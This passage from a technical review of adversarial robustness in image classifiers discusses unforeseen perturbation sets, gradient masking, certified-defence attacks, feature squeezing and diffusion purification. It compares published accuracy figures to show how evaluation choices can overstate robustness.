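The penalty helped most against warping, which is not an $L_p$ perturbation and which the theorem on linear features doesn't cover. But for the $L_\infty$ source, it slightly lowered accuracy with the larger $L_2$ ball added, from 24.94% to 24.38%, and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by almost ten points.

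The scores in the last column are still very low. A program that gives every image the same label would score 10% on CIFAR-10 no matter what the attacker does, so the best of these models beats it by less than three points. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can be loose and that nobody knows whether expansion functions exist for neural networks in general.

### Choosing a set closer to human perception

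Another remedy is to train on a perturbation set broad enough to include many future attacks. Perceptual adversarial training limits how far the attacker can change an image by LPIPS distance, which compares a network's internal activations on two images. Two photographs that look alike can have a small LPIPS distance even if many of their pixels differ.

Dai and colleagues combined perceptual training with variation regularisation on CIFAR-10 and tested it against the union of $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ balls, warping and recolouring. With a training radius of 0.5, regularisation raised accuracy against this union from 2.1% to 24.9%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 86.6% to 85.1%. With a radius of 1, perceptual training alone reached 27.8%, and regularisation added one percentage point. These accuracies against the union are well above those from $L_\infty$ or $L_2$ training, but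 a large part of the union lies inside the set of perturbations used in perceptual training.

The distortions in ImageNet-UA provide a separate test. Kaufmann and colleagues compared ResNet-50 models on 100 ImageNet classes:

| Training | Unaltered images | Average of eight distortions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.7% | 3.2% |
| $L_\infty$ | 79.7% | 17.5% |
| $L_2$ | 71.6% | 25.0% |
| Perceptual | 75.0% | 26.2% |
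| Perceptual, with variation penalty | 69.4% | 29.5% |

Perceptual training beat $L_2$ training by only 1.2 points here. Elsewhere in the paper, Kaufmann and colleagues give the best $L_p$ baseline as 22.6%, which would make the gain 3.6 points. The variation penalty added another 3.3 points but reduced accuracy on unaltered images.

Data augmentation can improve accuracy under the distortions without lowering accuracy on unaltered images. PixMix, an augmentation method, does little by itself, with an average accuracy of 15.0% under the distortions on CIFAR-10. When Kaufmann and colleagues added it to $L_\infty$ training at radius 4/255, that average rose from 37.3% to 45.1%, and accuracy on unaltered images rose from 89.3% to 91.4%.

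Worst-case results are lower than these averages. On *MultiRobustBench* (2023), a leaderboard for models that face several kinds of attack, the highest worst-case score was 3.3%.

More recent figures are higher, but they come from an easier test. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* fine-tuned 40 pretrained networks for robustness on six small datasets, with two loss functions and three training schedules, and tested each of the 1,440 resulting configurations under five conditions. The best, a ConvNeXt-base trained with TRADES, averaged about 66% accuracy over all datasets and conditions. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the model's predictions on the original and altered images. On two of the datasets, the best configuration exceeded 80% under every condition.

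Of the five conditions the paper describes as unseen in training, only the $L_1$ ball, the $L_2$ ball and the common corruptions, such as blur and snow, are new. The other two are unaltered images and the $L_\infty$ ball of radius 4/255 that the training used. The corruptions also involve no attacker searching for the worst version. Kaufmann and colleagues found that optimising their distortions, rather than choosing them at random, lowered a standard ResNet-50's average accuracy from 55.2% to 1.6%. The 66% average is therefore not evidence of progress on the worst-case problem that *MultiRobustBench* measures.

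The study is more useful for comparing design choices under fixed conditions. Large networks generally did better than small ones. The rankings of large networks were also more closely related across conditions, with an average rank correlation strength of 0.85, compared with 0.61 for small networks. These averages ignore the sign of each correlation, so a high value doesn't by itself prove that networks robust to one condition were also robust to the others.

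### Updating a deployed model

A defender can also change the model after a new attack appears. *Position* describes attackers whose list of known perturbation sets grows over time. Each time the list grows, the defender can build an attack procedure for the new set, train the model further and deploy the result. This ability to regain robustness can be called adversarial resilience. It depends on how quickly the defender notices an attack, how long the update takes and how much of its earlier robustness the model keeps.

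The CIFAR-10 results of Tramèr and Boneh suggest that an update should include the old sets as well as the new one, since their network trained only on rotations and shifts had no robustness to $L_\infty$ perturbations. But the computation their training methods need grows in proportion to the number of sets. Even a defender who trains only on the worst image has to run every attack to find it.

Shorter training takes less compute but may give worse results. In *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, the best configuration after 50 passes through the training data had a total score 61% higher than the best after five. On the five-pass schedule, networks that had already undergone adversarial training did best, so a robust starting point may make quick updates easier. This evidence is indirect because the study adapted networks to new datasets, not new perturbation sets.

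The attack keeps working until the defence is updated. An ad-blocker can tolerate this delay, since a missed advertisement does little harm, but a system whose errors can't be undone needs to be robust to the new perturbation set before the first attack.

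## How confusing the two misleads robustness claims

When an attack succeeds, the defender has to decide whether to search the old perturbation set better or plan for a larger one. Confusing the two problems leads to false robustness claims even when every measurement is correct, because the claims rely on a premise that nobody has checked.

### Treating a break outside the set as a refutation

An altered image can look like the original $x$ without belonging to $S(x)$, so a model that misclassifies it may still satisfy its robustness claim.

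Mądry and colleagues held a public competition to attack their adversarially trained MNIST network, in which entrants could change each pixel by at most 0.3. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, dropped this limit. Their attack, EAD (elastic-net attack to deep neural networks), looks for an image $x'$ that minimises

$$c\, f(x',t) + \beta\,\|x'-x\|_1 + \|x'-x\|_2^2, \qquad f(x',t) = \max\Big\{\max_{j\ne t} z(x')_j - z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big\},$$

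where $t$ is the class the attacker wants. The $L_1$ term favours changing a few pixels by a large amount over changing many by a little. The number $\kappa$ sets how far the score of class $t$ must exceed the others before the attack stops trying to raise it. Sharma and Chen built their images against three undefended networks and submitted them to the defended one, so a larger $\kappa$ made an image more likely to transfer but also changed it more. The table shows untargeted attacks on 1,000 test images, with distances averaged over the successful ones.

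| Attack | Success rate | $L_1$ distance | $L_\infty$ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAD, $\kappa = 10$ | 39.9% | 19.2 | 0.80 |
| EAD, $\kappa = 30$ | 94.5% | 34.3 | 0.97 |
| EAD, $\kappa = 50$ | 99.6% | 57.7 | 1.00 |
| PGD, radius 0.8 | 99.9% | 270.5 | 0.80 |

The average $L_\infty$ distance is far above 0.3 in every row, so these success rates do not measure robustness on the competition's perturbation set. Sharma and Chen conclude instead that the 0.3 limit is unrealistic and that $L_\infty$ distance alone is a poor measure of how altered an image looks.

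Their evidence for this is weaker than the 99.6% suggests. The pictures they use to show how little EAD distorts an image were made at $\kappa = 10$, where fewer than half the attacks succeeded. At $\kappa = 50$ the total change is three times as large, equivalent to turning about 58 of the image's 784 pixels from black to white. Still, the results show that an attacker without access to the defended network can fool it with sparse changes that the 0.3 limit excludes.

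The defender can't easily respond by enlarging the ball. When Sharma and Chen retrained the network at radius 0.3, it reached 98.16% accuracy on unaltered images and 91.14% under PGD. At radius 0.4, both figures fell to 11.35%, about what a model would score by giving every image the same label. The training method caused this failure, since the network verified by Tjeng and colleagues was robust on about half the test images at the same radius.

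Such disputes extend to certified defences. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi et al., 2020) describes the "Shadow Attack", which makes a certified classifier give a wrong answer and issue a certificate for it. The attack does not require the perturbation to be small. *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) explains that the attack's objective combines the classification loss with three penalties that keep the change inconspicuous. One limits changes in colour, another favours smooth perturbations, and the last keeps the changes in the three colour channels similar.

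An attack can succeed against a certified model without making any certificate false. Suppose a model answers A for inputs below 0.5 and B for all others, and its certificates cover a radius of 0.1. For the input 0.3, the certificate correctly guarantees the answer A for every input from 0.2 to 0.4. An attacker changes the input to 0.7, which is outside that range. The model answers B, and a second certificate correctly guarantees B for every input from 0.6 to 0.8. If the true label of the altered input is still A, the model's answer is wrong even though both certificates are valid.

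This works only if the attacker changes the input by more than twice the certified radius. Suppose the model has valid certificates of radius $\varepsilon$ at both the original input $x$ and the altered input $x'$, with different answers. If the two inputs were at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, their midpoint would lie within $\varepsilon$ of each, and the model would have to give both answers there, which is impossible.

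A later version of *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) describes these images as "technically outside the adversarial model" and as "ultimately bypassing the defense". Both descriptions can be true if "the defence" means a system that trusts certified answers. *Breaking certified defenses* states that the attack does not invalidate the certificates, and warns against treating them as a sign that a label is correct. An evaluator testing the defence knows the correct label and can check the answer at the centre of the ball. A deployed system has only the submitted image, so it cannot make this check, and its certificate proves only that nearby images get the same answer.

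### Mistaking many attacks for broad evidence

A defence paper may report high accuracy under $L_\infty$, $L_1$ and $L_2$ attacks and conclude that the model is broadly robust. This assumes that each attack would probably have found any adversarial examples in its own perturbation set. If all the attacks follow the same gradient, a single fault in that gradient can make them all fail, and ten failed attacks may provide little more evidence of robustness than one.

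The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues is the clearest case. Nearly every MNIST pixel is either black (0) or white (1). Tramèr and Boneh inspected the network's first layer and found three filters with a single large weight, which act as thresholds on individual pixels:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha(x_i - 0.3)) \quad \text{or} \quad \mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha(x_i - 0.7)), \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

An attacker with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.3 can raise a black pixel to at most 0.3, where the first kind of filter still outputs zero, and lower a white pixel only to 0.7, so the strong filters never switch on or off. PGD can still search the ball effectively because the loss inside it is smooth, though rather flat.

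An attacker with an $L_1$ budget of 10 can turn ten black pixels completely white, and one with an $L_2$ budget of 2 can turn four. One of the filters has $\alpha \approx 1.34$, so raising its pixel from 0 to 1 changes its output from 0 to about 0.94. But the filter's slope is zero until the pixel passes 0.3. The gradient at a black pixel doesn't reveal this jump, so the attacker doesn't know which pixels to change.

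Tramèr and Boneh trained their own networks and attacked them with and without gradients. For $L_1$ they used SLIDE, a version of PGD that changes the pixels with the largest gradient entries at each step, and the Pointwise Attack, a decision-based method, which means it uses only the model's predicted labels. The Pointwise Attack adds black and white specks until the model makes a mistake, then restores as many pixels as it can while keeping the prediction wrong. For $L_2$ they used PGD and the Boundary Attack, which is also decision-based. The columns for all attacks include one more gradient attack for each norm.

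| Training | $L_1$: SLIDE | $L_1$: Pointwise | $L_1$: all attacks | $L_2$: PGD | $L_2$: Boundary | $L_2$: all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 13.0% | 72.1% | 12.4% | 11.0% | 31.0% | 8.5% |
| $L_\infty$ | 66.9% | 15.0% | 12.1% | 78.1% | 14.0% | 11.3% |
| $L_1$ | 78.6% | 91.6% | 78.5% | 53.0% | 69.7% | 50.6% |
| $L_2$ | 70.4% | 89.7% | 68.0% | 74.7% | 81.7% | 71.8% |
| All three, worst attacked image | 72.1% | 69.6% | 62.6% | 75.7% | 59.7% | 56.0% |

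For the standard, $L_1$-trained and $L_2$-trained networks, the gradient attacks were stronger, as expected when gradients are useful. For the $L_\infty$-trained network, the gradient-free attacks were much stronger. Someone who tested only with PGD would conclude that this network resisted $L_2$ perturbations better than the $L_2$-trained network, by 78.1% to 74.7%. With all the attacks, the figures fall to 11.3% and 71.8%, respectively.

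The network trained on all three sets also learned to use thresholds. Its accuracy was at least 70% under each gradient attack, on any of the sets, but only 52.4% under the full collection of attacks. Tramèr and Boneh describe this figure in their introduction as the accuracy under gradient-free attacks, but their detailed results show that it also includes gradient attacks. An image counts as correct only if every attack on it fails. Gradient masking by the thresholds therefore explains only part of the drop, and the rest comes from combining attacks that succeed on different images.

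The year before, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, had found the same fault in the released network of Mądry and colleagues. With an $L_2$ budget of 1.5, seven attacks that relied on gradients left accuracy between 88% and 96%. Three used the network's own gradients, three estimated gradients from its scores, and one transferred images from a substitute network. The Boundary Attack, which does not use gradients, reduced accuracy to 37%. Attacks that estimated the gradients did no better than attacks that computed them, so an attack can avoid the backward pass and still fail because of the same flat slopes.

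Schott and colleagues also let the attacker change up to 12 pixels by any amount. The Pointwise Attack then reduced the defended network to 0% accuracy, compared with 19% for an ordinary network. Training against one set of perturbations had apparently made the model less robust to another, and most of the gradient-based $L_2$ tests did not reveal this.

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, repeated the experiment with their own networks, more attacks and ten random restarts for most of them. They also proposed a training method called multi steepest descent (MSD). At each iteration of the inner search, MSD tries one step for each norm, projects each result into the corresponding ball, and keeps the one with the highest loss. The table shows MNIST accuracy, with radii of 0.3, 2 and 10 for $L_\infty$, $L_2$ and $L_1$.

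| Training | $L_1$: PGD | $L_1$: Pointwise | $L_1$: all attacks | All attacks on all three sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ only | 61.8% | 5.3% | 4.2% | 3.7% |
| All three, all attacked images | 66.5% | 45.4% | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| All three, worst attacked image | 61.2% | 65.3% | 52.6% | 42.1% |
| MSD | 70.4% | 70.7% | 65.0% | 58.4% |

The four networks' accuracies are within ten points of each other under PGD but more than 50 points apart under all attacks. Maini and colleagues found the same pattern across many training settings. Nearly every network kept more than 50% accuracy against gradient attacks alone, and a single gradient-free attack caused most of the drop under all attacks. Networks with fewer threshold filters also did better against gradient-free attacks, which fits Tramèr and Boneh's explanation.

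Even the 58.4% depends on the attacks used. The same MSD network scored 65.2% against a set of attacks closer to Tramèr and Boneh's, run without restarts.

Thresholds work well on MNIST because its pixels are almost binary, and the problem is less visible on colour photographs. When Tramèr and Boneh attacked an $L_\infty$-trained CIFAR-10 network with an $L_1$ budget of 2000/255, the gradient-based SLIDE attack reduced accuracy to 19.4%, while the gradient-free Pointwise Attack reduced it only to 52.7%. Using the gradient-free attack alone would have overstated the network's robustness. Neither kind of attack is reliable enough to be the only test on every dataset.

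### Diffusion purification and unseen threats

Purification seems well suited to unforeseen attacks because developers don't have to train the generative model on any particular perturbation. But only testing can show whether it works on several perturbation sets, and evaluators have often used the same search method on all of them.

Lee and Kim's two measurements of DiffPure on the CIFAR-10 $L_\infty$ ball, one with adjoint gradients and one with a shorter loop, differed by almost 28 points. In *AMRM-Pure*, Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026) report 42.20% robust accuracy for the same purifier and ball under 200 steps of PGD, with 20 random draws per step and gradients of the full process. They report 78.53% under BPDA in another test with a smaller classifier. A comparison across several perturbation sets could overstate robustness on all of them if it used adjoint gradients or BPDA throughout.

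Dou and colleagues propose their own purifier, which hides some patches of an image and reconstructs them from the rest. Adversarial perturbations make the reconstruction worse, so the purifier adjusts the image to reduce the reconstruction error. The strongest version uses MaskDiT, a diffusion model, and fine-tunes it with a classification loss. Since this fine-tuning used the $L_\infty$ norm, Dou and colleagues count $L_1$ and $L_2$ perturbations as unseen threats. These are the paper's CIFAR-10 results, with figures for the $L_\infty$ ball from its main comparison.

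| Defence | $L_\infty$, radius 8/255 | $L_1$, radius 12 | $L_2$, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 42.20% | 44.30% | 60.80% |
| ADBM | 47.70% | 49.60% | 63.30% |
| AMRM-Pure with MaskDiT, fine-tuned | 62.13% | 65.11% | 73.57% |

All three defences do better on the unseen sets than on the $L_\infty$ ball. DiffPure does so without any fine-tuning on $L_\infty$ attacks, so the pattern probably reflects how hard it is for the attack search to find adversarial examples in these sets, and is not evidence that $L_\infty$ robustness transferred to them.

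The set-up of the comparison is also unclear. The section on unseen threats does not specify the attack, although the paper's default is PGD with 20 draws. It states that all the CIFAR-10 results use the large WideResNet-70-16 classifier. But 73.57% is also the paper's $L_2$ result for the smaller WideResNet-28-10, and two other tables give 75.50% and 69.57% for the large one. Differences in set-up may therefore explain some of the gap between the defences.

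For the $L_\infty$ ball, the paper reports enough attacks on the fine-tuned MaskDiT version to compare them directly. All results below use the smaller classifier.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 93.11% |
| Square, FAB and RayS, run as black-box attacks | 93.03–93.38% |
| BPDA with 20 draws | 85.41% |
| AutoAttack with full gradients | 75.83% |
| PGD with 200 steps and 20 draws | 62.13% |

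The three black-box attacks had almost no effect. Accuracy was slightly higher under two of them than with no attack, so it would be a mistake to count them as evidence of broad robustness.

Dou and colleagues note that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion models, so they use PGD for most tests. But they use AutoAttack to compare their defence with adversarial training, and report a lead of 75.83% to 63.35% over the best adversarially trained model. With the stronger PGD result, the lead disappears and the difference is about one point. That is too small to rank the models, since each test used 512 images and has a sampling error of about two points.

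Even PGD with exact gradients may be a weak search here. As the paper prints it, each purification step is

$$x^{s} = \mathrm{Clip}\big(x^{s-1} - \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L_{\mathrm{rec}}(x^{s-1}))\big),$$

where $L_{\mathrm{rec}}$ is the reconstruction error. The derivative of the sign function, like that of rounding, is zero almost everywhere. Unless a pixel hits the clipping limit, the exact derivative of the whole step is therefore that of the identity function. An attacker who follows the exact gradient has no information about how the purifier will respond to a small change in the image. Replacing the sign with a smooth function on the backward pass would supply some.

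If the BPDA test used the identity as its stand-in, its gradients should have been nearly the same as PGD's. The 23-point gap between the two results would then have to come from other settings or from code that differs from the printed formula. Until someone explains the gap, we don't know how tight an upper bound 62.13% is, and the same is true of the $L_1$ and $L_2$ figures from the same kind of search.

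### Training on one more attack

When a model survives one attack but fails against another, its defender may conclude that the second attack was missing from training and add it. This makes sense if the second attack uses a new perturbation set. If it searches the same set as the first, the defender is assuming that more training examples will remove the fault that made the first attack fail.

Adversarial training does not penalise that fault. It lowers the loss on the images that the search finds, and it can do this by making the network's errors harder for the search to find, which Uesato and colleagues call obscurity, without making the network more robust.

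The simplest example involves one-step attacks. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) summarises earlier work by Tramèr and colleagues, who found that a network trained on its own one-step adversarial examples can learn gradients that lead the attack to "easy" examples. The training loss falls, but the network no longer learns much from them. To counter this, they took some of the examples from other networks, whose gradients the network being trained can't change.

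Stronger attacks don't remove the problem. On MNIST, Tramèr and Boneh's $L_\infty$-trained network had a lower training loss under gradient-based $L_1$ and $L_2$ attacks than the networks trained on those attacks. Masking gradients was therefore the better solution to the training problem as posed. The $L_1$ and $L_2$ networks became robust because their training happened to reach a solution with a higher loss. When Tramèr and Boneh added the $L_1$ and $L_2$ attacks to $L_\infty$ training, the network kept its thresholds and still masked gradients for the added attacks.

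Maini and colleagues report a more extreme result on CIFAR-10, where a network trained on an $L_1$ attack was less robust to $L_1$ attacks than networks trained only on $L_2$ or $L_\infty$ attacks. The first network was trained on PGD within an $L_1$ ball of radius 12. It kept 69.1% accuracy under that attack, but 8.4% under the Pointwise Attack and 7.9% under all the $L_1$ attacks together. Against the same set of $L_1$ attacks, the $L_2$-trained network kept 46.6% and the $L_\infty$-trained network kept 16.0%.

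Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network that kept 66.2% accuracy under all their $L_1$ attacks, at a radius of about 7.8, so the $L_1$ ball was not the obstacle. They had a similar problem at first, when SLIDE always changed the same share of pixels and the network overfitted to the attack, so they varied the share at random during training. Maini and colleagues also varied the number of pixels changed, between 5 and 20, but their $L_1$ network still failed. The two studies used different networks and radii, so it isn't clear which difference mattered.

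Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training also failed because the training attack missed many of the adversarial examples in the set it searched. Adding BPDA images to the training data as another "attack type" would leave the encoding in place, and exposing the next failure might then require a different search.

A defender can avoid this by first checking whether the successful image belongs to the original set. If it does, the earlier robustness figure was too high, and the defender needs to replace the inner search or remove the component that blocks it. Extra attacks on the same set can help if they bring the training search closer to the true maximum. Training on the worst attacked image worked reasonably well on MNIST only after Maini and colleagues added restarts and steps to their $L_1$ attack. Such changes improve the search over a known set, but they give no reason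 to expect robustness to a new one.

If the image lies outside the original set, improving the old search won't help. The defender then has to decide whether the new set matters in practice and, if so, train and test on that set as well.

### Averaging where the attacker can choose

A paper that tests several attacks often reports the average accuracy. Calling this average the model's robustness assumes that the attacker can't choose the attack that works best on each image. For perturbation sets $S_1, \dots, S_n$, the accuracy against an attacker who can choose any of them is the robust accuracy on their union, which satisfies

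$$\mathrm{RA}_{S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_n} \;\le\; \min_i \mathrm{RA}_{S_i} \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{RA}_{S_i} .$$

The first inequality holds because an image that survives every set also survives each one separately. The second holds because a minimum can't exceed an average.

Suppose an evaluator runs three attacks on ten images that two models classify correctly when unaltered.

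| | Model M | Model N |
|---|---|---|
| Images broken by attack 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Images broken by attack 2 | 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Images broken by attack 3 | 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Average accuracy | 80% | 70% |
| Lowest accuracy under one attack | 80% | 70% |
| Accuracy when the attacker chooses per image | 40% | 70% |

Model M has higher accuracy than model N both on average and under the worst single attack. But an attacker who can choose the attack for each image breaks six of model M's images and only three of model N's. An evaluator can't work this out from the three separate accuracies without knowing which images failed. If attack $i$ leaves accuracy $a_i$, the combined accuracy can be as low as $1 - \sum_i (1 - a_i)$ (or zero, if that is negative) and as high as the smallest $a_i$. For model M the range is 40% to 80%, so an evaluator has to combine the results image by image.

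The choice of score changes the ranking of real networks too. These are the MNIST results of Tramèr and Boneh:

| Training | $L_\infty$ | $L_1$ | $L_2$ | Average | Worst case per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 38.2% | 6.8% |
| $L_1$ | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 43.0% | 0.0% |
| $L_2$ | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 46.7% | 0.4% |
| All three, worst attacked image | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 63.4% | 52.4% |

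Among the three specialised networks, the $L_2$-trained one has the highest average and the $L_\infty$-trained one has the lowest. Against an attacker who can choose the set, the $L_\infty$-trained network does best, though 6.8% is too low to be of much practical use. The average doesn't show that the other two fail almost completely on one set.

Reporting accuracy on the worst single perturbation set is better than averaging across sets, but it can still overstate robustness. On CIFAR-10, the network that Maini and colleagues trained on the worst attacked version of each image had accuracies of 44.9%, 61.7% and 39.4% on the $L_\infty$, $L_2$ and $L_1$ balls. When an image counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly under the attacks from all three balls, accuracy was 34.9%, which is 4.5 points below the lowest of these.

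The same problem arises when several attacks search one set. In the last row of the MNIST table, the 62.6% accuracy for $L_1$ is the combined result of three attacks that separately left accuracies of 72.1%, 70.0% and 69.6%. Schott and colleagues likewise found that combining attacks often did better than any single attack, because different attacks worked best on different images.

Averaging accuracy over attacks on one set does not give a meaningful measure of robust accuracy, because adding a useless attack raises the average. For the fine-tuned purifier of Dou and colleagues, averaging the PGD result with the three black-box results would give about 85%, even though robust accuracy was at most about 62% under PGD alone.

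An average over different perturbation sets is the right measure if chance determines which distortion an image receives. It also helps researchers study how training for one set affects robustness to another. Tramèr and Boneh use it for this second purpose, but consider the per-image worst case more natural for security. The ImageNet-UA average has the same limitation as a security measure, because it describes an attacker who must use a randomly assigned distortion.

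Scoring the worst case per image covers an attacker who picks one kind of perturbation for each image, but not one who combines several kinds on the same image. Tramèr and Boneh tested such combinations by splitting the budget. For a fraction $\beta$ between 0 and 1, the attacker could rotate an image by up to $30\beta$ degrees, shift it by up to $3\beta$ pixels and then use a fraction $1 - \beta$ of the $L_\infty$ budget.

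| Dataset and perturbations | One kind per image | Mixtures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, $L_\infty$ with rotations and shifts | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ with rotations and shifts | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ with $L_1$ | 61.1% | 58.0% |

Mixing $L_\infty$ and $L_1$ perturbations helped the attacker only slightly. Tramèr and Boneh prove that such mixtures give no advantage against a linear classifier, and neural networks are often close to linear near an image. Adding rotations and shifts helped more. An image that is both slightly rotated and slightly noisy may belong to neither of the original sets, so these results don't refute a claim of robustness to the union of those sets. A defender who expects attackers to combine perturbations has to include the mixtures in the stated set.

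## Cases where the perturbation set is disputed or unstated

An evaluator decides whether an attack is adaptive or unforeseen by checking whether the altered input belongs to the stated perturbation set. This check has no clear answer if the defender never specified the set's size, or if an attacker combines two allowed changes. Some defences also limit what the attacker can see, and many language-model defences state no set.

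### Feature squeezing and the size of the budget

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, proposed a detector that compares a network's answer on an image with its answers on simplified copies. One simplification, or squeezer, reduces the number of colour levels, and another replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. If $g(x)$ is the network's vector of class probabilities and $s_i$ is a squeezer, the detector computes

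$$\max_i \|g(x) - g(s_i(x))\|_1 ,$$

which lies between 0 and 2. It rejects the image if this score exceeds a threshold, chosen so that it rejects about 5% of clean images. On standard attacks that took no account of the detector, it caught 98% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST and about 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) designed an attack for this detector. It searched for a wrong answer at a small $L_2$ distance, with no upper limit on that distance, using gradients from both the original image and its median-filtered copy. They left the squeezer that reduces colour levels out of the gradient calculation because it gives no usable gradient. They restarted the search from several random points and kept only images that the full detector accepted. The attack succeeded on every image, with an average $L_2$ distance of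 4.76 on MNIST and 0.601 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.38 and 0.214 for undefended networks.

Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, strengthened existing attacks that do not account for the detector. For EAD, which favours sparse changes, they raised $\kappa$, the margin by which the wrong class must win. For an iterative version of FGSM, they raised the $L_\infty$ radius. The table shows untargeted attacks on the MNIST detector.

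| Attack | Designed for the detector | Success rate | Average $L_2$ distance | Average $L_\infty$ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted attack, early detector | Yes | 100% | 4.76 | – |
| Adapted attack, stricter detector | Yes | 68% | 2.80 | 0.79 |
| EAD, $\kappa = 10$ | No | 24% | 2.29 | 0.88 |
| EAD, $\kappa = 40$ | No | 97% | 3.80 | 0.97 |
| Iterative FGSM | No | 100% | 10.17 | 0.90 |

The second row comes from Xu and colleagues, who re-ran the adapted attack on a different network and lowered the detector's threshold from 0.3076 to 0.0029. They objected that the attack's success rate was not a useful measure of robustness, because an attacker who may change any pixel by any amount can always force an error. When they limited the changes to 0.3 per pixel, the attack succeeded on 1% of images.

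The paper defines an adversarial example as a misclassified image within distance $\epsilon$ of the original, but gives no value for $\epsilon$. The reply to the adapted attack uses 0.3 because many other papers treat it as reasonable, but it is unclear whether the defence had that limit. If it did, the typical successes in the table fall outside the perturbation set and are not evidence about robustness within it.

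There is good reason to expect some real robustness within that limit, because on MNIST the detector rounds each pixel to black or white. A change of at most 0.3 cannot flip a pixel that starts below 0.2 or above 0.8, as nearly all MNIST pixels do. If the network still gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on the rounded image, it can misclassify the unrounded image only by giving that class at most 0.5 there. Both probability vectors add up to 1, so the score is at least twice the difference, or 0.98, far above the threshold of 0.0029. An undetected error must therefore come from the few grey pixels that can still flip.

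The 1% success rate is weaker evidence, because the attack minimised $L_2$ distance and was not designed to search an $L_\infty$ ball. A better attack would choose which grey pixels to flip. With ten such pixels, an attacker could check all 1,024 possible rounded images, but with 50 there are about $10^{15}$.

Xu and colleagues also presented the detector mainly as a defence against attackers who don't adapt to it, and wrote that its robustness to adaptive attackers needed further study. The attack by He and colleagues adapts to the detector, so it falls outside the main claim. EAD ignores the detector, yet at $\kappa = 40$ it succeeded 97% of the time. EAD is therefore more direct evidence against the main claim, unless that claim also included a distance limit that rules it out.

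In Xu and colleagues' own tests on CIFAR-10, the detector caught only 55% of successful examples from iterative FGSM at a very small radius of 0.008, about two colour levels out of 255. The rest got past it without an adapted search or a larger budget.

Sharma and Chen suggest testing defences at the largest distortion that still leaves the image looking similar to the original. No $L_\infty$ radius can express this rule. They concede that iterative FGSM visibly distorts MNIST images at an $L_\infty$ distance of 0.90, but they consider EAD's images acceptable at distances up to 0.96 because EAD changes fewer pixels.

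Carlini and colleagues list both attack papers among works that exposed "incorrect or incomplete evaluations". That description fits both, but it doesn't specify whether the original evaluation used too weak a search or too small a perturbation set. Publishing the distance for every image, not just the average, would let readers calculate the success rate at any limit the defender later accepts.

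### Combining two foreseen perturbations

A defender who claims robustness to "$L_\infty$ noise and rotations" could mean any of three sets. The attacker might have to choose one kind of change for each image, might split a single budget between the two, or might use both at full strength. Call these sets $S_{\text{either}}$, $S_{\text{split}}$ and $S_{\text{both}}$. Each contains the one before it, so

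$$\mathrm{RA}_{S_{\text{either}}} \ge \mathrm{RA}_{S_{\text{split}}} \ge \mathrm{RA}_{S_{\text{both}}} .$$

Tramèr and Boneh tested attacks that split the budget between two types of perturbation. Combining noise with rotations and shifts strengthened these attacks more than combining two kinds of $L_p$ noise did.

A linear classifier shows why two kinds of noise gain little from mixing. The most that an $L_p$ perturbation can lower the correct class's score is proportional to its radius. Suppose one kind of noise can lower the score by $a$ at full budget and the other by $b$. An attacker who spends a fraction $\beta$ on the first and the rest on the second can lower it by at most

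$$\beta a + (1-\beta) b \le \max(a, b),$$

so it is at least as good to spend everything on the stronger kind. Tramèr and Boneh extend this result to models that are linear within the two balls. It does not hold for every model, though. They also describe a setting where a non-linear model can resist $L_\infty$ and $L_1$ perturbations separately but no model can resist mixtures of them.

The effect of a rotation need not be proportional to its budget. In a simplified problem where a rotation or shift moves the strong feature to one of $N$ positions, the attacker picks the position where the classifier gives that feature the least weight. Halving the budget halves the number of positions, but those left may include one that is nearly as bad for the classifier. Suppose the attacker must lower the score by 1 to cause an error. A full rotation budget lowers the score by 0.8 and half the budget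 lowers it by 0.7, while the figures for noise are 0.8 and 0.4. Neither full budget is enough alone, but half of each combined lowers the score by 1.1, which causes an error.

Tramèr and Boneh prove that, in this problem, an attack that mixes $L_\infty$ noise with rotations is strictly stronger than one that chooses between them. The proof covers linear classifiers that give every feature a positive weight and the strong feature the largest weight.

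An image that can be reached only by combining noise and rotation lies outside $S_{\text{either}}$, which allows one or the other. If the defender claimed robustness only on that set, the attack is unforeseen, even though the defender had foreseen each change separately. If the claim covers images that split the budget between the two changes, the same image is a valid counterexample. When a paper mentions only "noise and rotations", a reader could reasonably expect protection for an image that is slightly noisy and slightly rotated, so the defender should say so if the claim excludes it.

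### Attackers who see only scores

Some online services return class probabilities but keep the model's weights private. A defence can alter these probabilities to mislead attackers who estimate gradients from them, while leaving the predicted class unchanged. This deliberate gradient masking cannot improve robust accuracy, because the model still misclassifies the same inputs.

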